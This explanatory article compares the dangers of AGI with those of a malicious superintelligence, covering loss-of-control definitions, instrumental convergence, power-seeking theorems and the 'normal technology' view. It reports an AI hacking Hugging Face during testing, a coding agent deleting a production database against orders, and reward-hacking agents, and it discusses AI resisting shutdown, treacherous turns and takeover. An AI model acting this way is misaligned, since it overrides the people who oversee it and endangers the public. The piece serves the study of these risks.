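# The dangers of artificial general intelligence compared with those of a malicious superintelligence, and how forecasters judge them

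## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and some of their executives and staff warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Such warnings often make people picture a superintelligence that wants to harm them. Researchers disagree about whether AGI could be as dangerous as that, or whether its dangers are ordinary hazards, meaning misuse, accidents, and damage to institutions or the economy.

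The idea of the hostile machine is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who ban machinery for fear of what it may become, and in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the book when he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial servants revolt and kill most of humanity. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) comes closest to pure malice, with a military computer that kills everyone but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Other fictional machines act without malice, such as the defence computer in *Colossus* (1966), which takes over the world to carry out its instruction to prevent war.

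The question reached the mainstream news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. An OpenAI system had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested. Explanatory articles followed, including CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* and Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*.

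### From general intelligence to superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how good the system has to be. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same company's safety plans for the level just below superhuman, a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. People who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive may just have different levels in mind.

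A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any individual, however clever. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, gave CBS News the stronger example of an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together. A machine could outperform every individual without matching Tegmark's example, because organisations and societies do things that no single person can.

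The step from AGI to superintelligence matters first because it makes supervision harder. A human expert can in principle check the work of a system that is about as capable as they are. Shah and colleagues write that oversight becomes difficult once the system's abilities exceed the overseer's, and more difficult as the gap widens. They also point out that the boundary between the two levels is blurred, because a developer who only automated existing human abilities, but ran them at much larger scale and speed, might get results beyond anything people accomplish.

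The comparison also depends on how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate scientific research, including research on AI, so that better systems produce still better ones in a runaway loop. AGI might then precede superintelligence by only a short time, and anyone judging its danger would have to include the danger of the systems it goes on to build. If superintelligence takes decades more, or never comes, AGI has to be judged by what it could do itself. Calling AGI "as dangerous as a superintelligence" can therefore mean that it could do as much harm itself, or that it would lead to a superintelligence.

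### Four sources of harm

A malicious AI wants to harm people as an end in itself. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, so it may harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals or as a means to them. People can also misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask. Finally, accidents and social damage can happen without any person or AI intending them.

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for the goal its behaviour is directed towards, and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts with a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, likewise defines deception and related capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, regardless of whether the system is conscious.

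Published schemes classify AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues divide them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues sort harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the defences differ. A developer restricts access to guard against a hostile user, but needs oversight and containment against a hostile AI and ordinary testing against honest error.

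Neither scheme separates malicious AI from indifferent AI. Both kinds would fall under "misalignment", a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. (Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.) An engineer choosing safeguards may not need to know whether a misaligned system hates people or disregards them, but anyone comparing AGI with a malicious superintelligence does need to know.

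For an epidemic of an engineered virus, misuse is the easiest route to trace in existing evidence. A person or group wants to cause the deaths, and the AI supplies skills they lack, such as how to obtain or construct a pathogen, simplify a procedure, or work out why an experiment keeps failing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is uncertain how far this help translates into finished weapons, since a would-be attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures.

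The same virus could come from a laboratory where no one intended harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. A hypothetical biological counterpart is a system that helps design a weakened virus for a vaccine and proposes a change without predicting that it will make the virus spread more easily. Human staff might not catch the error. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Competition could add to the danger if rival laboratories each dropped a check or two to keep pace, in which case no single decision would explain the outbreak.

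An indifferent AI might release the virus on purpose, though not for the sake of the deaths. In the Gulf News article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that an out-of-control future AI could use robots to make and spread new pathogens if it deemed people to be obstructing its goals. He stressed that such fears do not concern current systems. In his example the epidemic removes an obstacle, but it could also be a by-product if the system were running an experiment and had no reason to care whether the virus got out.

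A malicious AI could use the same robots, laboratory and virus, but the deaths would be its aim. An investigator who had only the virus could not tell which of the four sources had produced it. The sources differ in which safeguards might stop them. Vetting users does little against an AI that acts on its own, and testing for honest mistakes does little against a system that conceals what it is doing. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, however, might obstruct several routes.

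Real cases could combine the sources of danger. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Similarly, an AI that hates no one could use a group that already wanted an epidemic.

### Likelihood, severity and the scale of outcomes

The word "dangerous" combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The harm from a malicious superintelligence would be severe by definition, because the term describes something with enormous ability and the worst possible aims, but whether anyone will ever build one is uncertain. Developers are openly trying to build AGI, and the argument is largely about what would follow. Calling AGI "as dangerous" as a malicious superintelligence might therefore mean that it would be as bad if things went wrong, or that it is as large a risk after accounting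 for likelihood, and a person can accept one of these claims and reject the other.

Severity needs a scale of its own.

| Outcome | What happens | Can humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event | An incident kills dozens of people | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Possibly, at great cost |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity survives but loses control of its future for good | No |
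| Extinction | No humans remain | No |

With a world population of about eight billion, a global catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, over ten million times as many as in a harm event that kills fifty. Evidence about events of one size may be little help in judging events of the other. The table does not rank every outcome by deaths, since it places permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anybody, below a global catastrophe as something worse. That order rests on the value judgement that permanence outweighs a recoverable loss of life. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects.

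An AI takeover is a different event from extinction. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. *Colossus*, for example, ends with a computer ruling a living human population. An AI-assisted terrorist group could in principle start an epidemic that killed everyone without any AI holding power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that if people cannot regain control, the result need not be extinction, and could be anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. A takeover that people managed to reverse would be neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment. Takeover, extinction and permanent disempowerment therefore need separate forecasts.

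### Competing definitions of "loss of control"

Governments and AI companies more often speak of "loss of control", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the longer passage this comes from, which lists possible causes including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps that wording in its summary, but its chapter on the subject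 says that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, use one incident to show how the Code's definition of loss of control differs from the 2025 report's. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this incident because the users could not reliably direct the system, but the 2025 report's does not, because they regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to set the threshold so low, since the Code also classes loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant effect on the EU market.

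Researchers reviewed 130 works to find out what writers on the subject have in mind. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents, and twelve of those were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of the twelve ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation, one each. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

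Stix and colleagues then proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation*: limited harm that people can easily contain, below about $1.4 billion. The figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government has used for a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios belong here, both pandemics among them.
- *Strict loss of control*: maximal and permanent harm. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

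None of the twelve counts as a deviation. The map is useful for sorting, but it contains less information than it seems to. The axes are meant to show severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but both come from the same dollar estimate. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may inflate its share. They left out human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain, so the map doesn't cover a takeover that everyone survives.

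Definitions of loss of control also differ in how capable the AI must be. According to Stix and colleagues, some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control from the developer's standpoint, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They distinguish this from misalignment, since sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control. They also explain the common division between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system works around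 or against human oversight. Passive loss of control requires no hostile act by a machine, because people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

Finally, it matters whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as relative, so one group may keep it when another has lost it. If a superintelligence obeyed the handful of people who ran it, they would still have control by the developer's standard, but everyone else might have lost any say over it.

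## The view that a superintelligence need not be malicious to be as dangerous

Supporters of the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people rather than hateful. They think people would die because they were in its way or because it had a use for the energy and matter they depend on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized the idea in a line that his colleague Nate Soares quotes in *But why would the AI kill us?*: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

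The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument between 2008 and 2014, when there were no general-purpose AI systems to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares restated it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and added an account of how companies now train AI.

### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. A superintelligent system could therefore want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.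 On this view, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine would work out for itself that harming people is wrong, as many people expect it would.

Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about right and wrong and still have no motive to act on it. But the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire for something else might override whatever motivation moral beliefs supply, or a very intelligent system might never acquire those beliefs.

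Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still plan very well. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be unable to grasp them and still plan better than everyone else.

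The thesis allows for a kind, cruel or indifferent superintelligence, but it doesn't imply that the three are equally likely. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. *Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that his replies to critics rely on a machine having stable and overwhelming final goals, but that he claims only that a machine *could* have such goals.

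His one guess about likelihood was that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That guess now looks less secure, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. A model trained this way learns human ideas about value, whether or not it adopts them as goals.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

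In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even an AI with a harmless goal would be harmful unless its designers took care. He describes several "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would help it get both.

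Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, without feeling any drive to do so. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal.
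- *Goal-content integrity.* The agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody changes that goal.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- *Technological perfection.* Better technology gets more out of the same materials.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

Each of these reasons has exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to make itself trustworthy to a partner, and one with reliable advisers might not need to become smarter. The strength of the reasons also depends on the agent's power. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could acquire vast resources by building and launching a single self-replicating spacecraft. Even a modest goal might not restrain it. A system told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring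 resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

Bostrom accepts that a weaker agent without such technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. An AGI at roughly human level would have the same reasons to want resources as a superintelligence, but it might do better by working for people or trading with them than by fighting them. Instrumental convergence is therefore a much weaker argument about what AGI could do by itself.

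### From the digits of pi to human extinction

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. At first it runs on the company's computers, where the staff can switch it off or give it a new goal. Either would stop it from working on pi, so it has a reason to prevent both, even though it places no value on its own existence.

While the staff can still overrule a system designed to calculate digits, its best plan may be to behave well and get more hardware by being useful. Bostrom warns that it would cooperate only as long as doing so served its goal. As soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change. In *Superintelligence*, he called such a change the "treacherous turn".

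Suppose the AI has become powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. It always has a use for more computers and energy, because no number of digits is enough. People want the same energy and land for other things, and some of them may be trying to shut the AI down. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Killing people could be easier for the AI than watching them indefinitely.

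Soares argues that a superintelligence could mine asteroids and still take energy from Earth, even though Earth has little energy compared with the rest of the universe. If it is completely indifferent to life, it will use the energy in plants and animals whenever that energy is worth more than the resources needed to collect it. It could also build structures around the sun to capture sunlight, in which case the Earth would freeze and everyone would die even if the system never attacked anyone.

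This scenario involves no cruelty, but it requires a system that has a goal with no upper limit, no other goal that counts against killing people, and enough power to win. If any one of these were missing, the outcome would be different.

In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal treats the Hugging Face attack as a low-stakes case of harm without malice, because the OpenAI agents were intent on finishing their task and did not let federal law stop them. The attack shows that a system can do damage without hating anyone, but it is much weaker evidence that a system would go on to seek lasting power over people.

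### Why training might produce goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that companies don't write goals into modern AI, as someone did in the pi example. Engineers adjust billions of numerical weights until the system performs well, but they can't tell from the weights what its goals are. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and that they already do things nobody asked for. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, there is no faulty line of code for its developers to fix.

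Training rewards results, and on many tasks a system gets better results if it persistently pursues goals, so training should favour systems with goals. But training selects systems by their behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system will end up with a goal its developers didn't choose, and that this goal is extremely unlikely to match human values. They want governments to halt the development of general AI.

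Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many surviving children, but people use contraception, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. They can understand what evolution selected them for without caring about it. An AI might likewise understand what its developers wanted and still pursue a different goal.

Small experiments show how training can go wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several, including two with very simple agents, although he doubts that they support such a drastic conclusion. In the first, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry, which was a poor measure of what they wanted, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the second, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and when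 it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. That reward was sound, but the agent had learned a goal that matched it only in the training environment.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can watch what they are producing and change the training, much as breeders have deliberately made dogs friendlier. One could reply that breeders already know the basic character of the animal they start with, while AI developers don't. The strength of the comparison with evolution therefore depends on how much control developers have, and researchers have to study trained systems to find that out.

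### How indifference compares with malice

A malicious superintelligence would have a reason to hunt down survivors who neither threatened it nor had anything it could use, but an indifferent one would not. This difference matters most if an AI would give up little by sparing people, as Christiano argues in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend larger shares of their wealth on things they barely care about.

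If an AI would give up that little by sparing people, Christiano says, even a very slight preference could decide whether it does. It might leave people alone if it cared about them a tiny amount, or kill them if it slightly disliked them. Christiano thinks both preferences are plausible because the way minds form preferences is messy. An AI could then cause extinction without full-blown malice, though complete indifference might be rare.

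Soares replies that his essay is about a system that doesn't care at all, and that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. He and Yudkowsky also doubt that slight care would help. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that people who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could. An AI that liked having humans around might make similar "improvements" to them. It might also grant every wish, including the vengeful ones, or put digital copies of people in a simulation where the first person to master the simulation ruled the others for as long as it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

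These examples complicate the comparison because they include terrible suffering that no one intended. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to keep them alive in misery, but one that cared about them in the wrong way might do so by mistake. A malicious AI might do it deliberately, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story.

Bargaining might also avert the danger. An indifferent system might trade with people if they had something it wanted, or keep a promise if breaking it could leave the system worse off later. Soares expects this to work only until the system can make something better than a human trading partner out of the same matter. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are there largely because some people like them. Bargaining with a malicious system would be harder still, since it would want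 the harm itself, though it might accept a deal if it also wanted other things.

After gaining power, an indifferent superintelligence is less likely to cause extinction than a malicious one, because it is more likely to spare people or bargain with them. A malicious system's preference for suffering over death would affect how severe the outcome is. The two kinds of system can be equally bad if the measure is the number of deaths, or whether humanity permanently loses its future. If some lives are worse than death, the worst case is worse with a malicious system.

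Malice makes much more difference to the danger when the system is less powerful. A superintelligence that used up the sun would kill everyone whether it hated them or not. An indifferent AGI that could do only what a large organisation can do would leave most people alone, because they would be neither useful to it nor in its way.

### Why supporters think malice is unlikely

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that advanced AI "probably won't be malicious". He thought people who imagine a machine waking up and wanting to destroy them are treating it too much like a human. Bostrom makes the same point with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which wrongly assumed that aliens would share the artists' attraction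 to women. An alien might feel something like rivalry or resentment because it would have evolved, but a machine needn't have any such feelings.

Malice is also a fairly specific goal, because a system that wants people to suffer has to care about them in a particular way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe caring about people in the *right* way as a narrow target that developers are likely to miss. By the same reasoning, training would be unlikely to produce hatred by chance. This reasoning is weaker for systems that learn from human writing, which is full of both kindness and cruelty, because they already have the concepts that either goal would need.

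The argument leaves room for a superintelligence that is malicious. Bostrom writes that if designers can give a superintelligence a stable goal, we should expect it to pursue that goal, so its behavior would depend on what its designers wanted. Someone who wanted to cause mass death could want a machine that shared that aim. He also considers a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the original person, who could be cruel. Christiano's AI that slightly dislikes humans would be a milder case.

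If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can reliably choose an AI's goals, a would-be murderer couldn't reliably build a malicious superintelligence either. But a failed attempt could still produce an indifferent one. A person who can get an obedient system to carry out an attack doesn't need the system itself to be malicious.

### What "most possible goals" leaves out

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that power would be useful for many goals. His objection is that supporters move too quickly from there to catastrophe. He separates three claims:

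- *Goal Realization*: power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most wouldn't enjoy it. An argument for AI catastrophe has to show that a machine would lack such restraint. It also has to assume that advanced AI will behave like an agent that optimises for goals, which some philosophers doubt.

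Supporters can answer that a machine might well lack the values that hold Thorstad back, which is what they mean by misalignment. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people care about.

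Thorstad tests this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that sole aim. Its answer was that it would not, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally.

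Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the model's understanding was never in doubt, and that good behaviour now is little evidence of what a system will do once it has far more options. GPT-4o's answer doesn't show whether the model cares about people, since a system could give the same answer either way. But if good behaviour never counts against their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares need some other kind of evidence for it, such as what researchers find inside the models or how the models behave when nothing suggests they are being watched.

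### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They imagine an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

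Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the agent would get from the best possible plan starting in *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Under this definition, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever its goals turn out to be.

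Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle permanently in state B or state C. The rewards for the three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutting down gets the top reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises reward carries on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice leaves open at least as many futures as another, in a precise sense, then it is the better choice for at least as many ways of distributing the rewards. Since shutting down leaves only one future, staying on is better under most distributions.

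Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes five objections to such theorems, and his 2026 paper makes three against Turner and colleagues.

He first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent with power in the mathematical sense might use it to help people or save whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that killing people could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer people to interact with.

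Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem now implies that the agent will tend to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

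Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals. An agent acts on the values it has, and the fact that we can imagine rearranging them doesn't show that it could easily have had different ones. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he came close to having that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of arrangements in which he would harm her, without making him any more dangerous.

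In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner accepts part of this. He thinks they show that if you pick agents from a large collection in a certain way, some will seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent probably will. He points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards trained agents. Thorstad thinks many of his own criticisms also apply to results built on the same model.

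Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on the theorems, because they argue that training doesn't determine which goals a system ends up with. Thorstad's criticisms concern how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, not how deadly it would be if someone built one. He and Gallow both conclude that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires specific assumptions about how a system learns and what it learns from, beyond the assumption that it is an intelligent agent.

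## The view that AI's dangers are those of an ordinary technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and that people can and should stay in control of it. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor. In their sense, a normal technology can still be important. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI might transform the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

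Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to make sure that organisations keep control of the AI they use. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also thinks fears of extinction are overblown, but according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), he co-founded a political fund that campaigns against people who want AI regulation.

### Why powerful AI might change the world slowly

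Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between inventing an AI method and using it. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use through society. Invention can speed up without the other three keeping pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and harms come from deployment, so they care more about how fast AI spreads than about how fast it improves.

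Electric power spread slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected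 diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Learning in the real world takes time too. The game-playing system AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to beat any human at chess, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers could add cars to the road only as fast as safety allowed.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The group thinks hospitals and courts are poor guides to the pace of AI adoption, because the most aggressive adopters set it. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

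These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. (Some reporters suspected this had happened in April 2025, but the US government denied it.) Hours of use are a better guide to AI's effect on wages and output than to its effect on a few important decisions.

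AI may not have to spread through the economy to be dangerous, however, so slow diffusion is a weaker argument against its dangers than against rapid job losses. The AI Futures Project's argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using their own products, so little would stop them from using AI to build better AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept a similar point about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

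### Could AI research speed itself up?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take on a gradually larger share of AI research, with no single moment when the loop begins. The Project agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but says a gradual process can still be extremely fast.

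It also disputes how much real-world practice AI needs. Self-driving cars took two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the difference may reflect how inefficiently today's systems learn, which could improve. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles commented on the article that beginners steer correctly by instinct and may be drawing on much older skills. If so, a human learner's speed is weaker evidence of how quickly a machine could learn from the same practice.

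So far there is little direct evidence on self-improvement. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their writings, includes an August 2026 article with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are very few, and even a firm result would describe only the agents of mid-2026.

### Why intelligence might not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But they think "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because what matters is power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. People can now alter the planet's climate, which our distant ancestors couldn't, though our brains are much the same. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and see AI as one more tool. They therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and expect those people to keep up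 with it at most tasks. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. More capable AI systems might gain more power, and more powerful systems might then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by restricting what AI systems can do.

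They also make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do these things and that people are already close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit of forecasting ability to be at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and again when researchers found better ways to combine forecasts, so anyone who had declared a limit in 1980 would have been wrong. The group admits that forecasting might now be near its maximum. But a limit on forecasting wouldn't settle whether AI could become dangerous, since a system could also gain power through hacking or scientific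 research.

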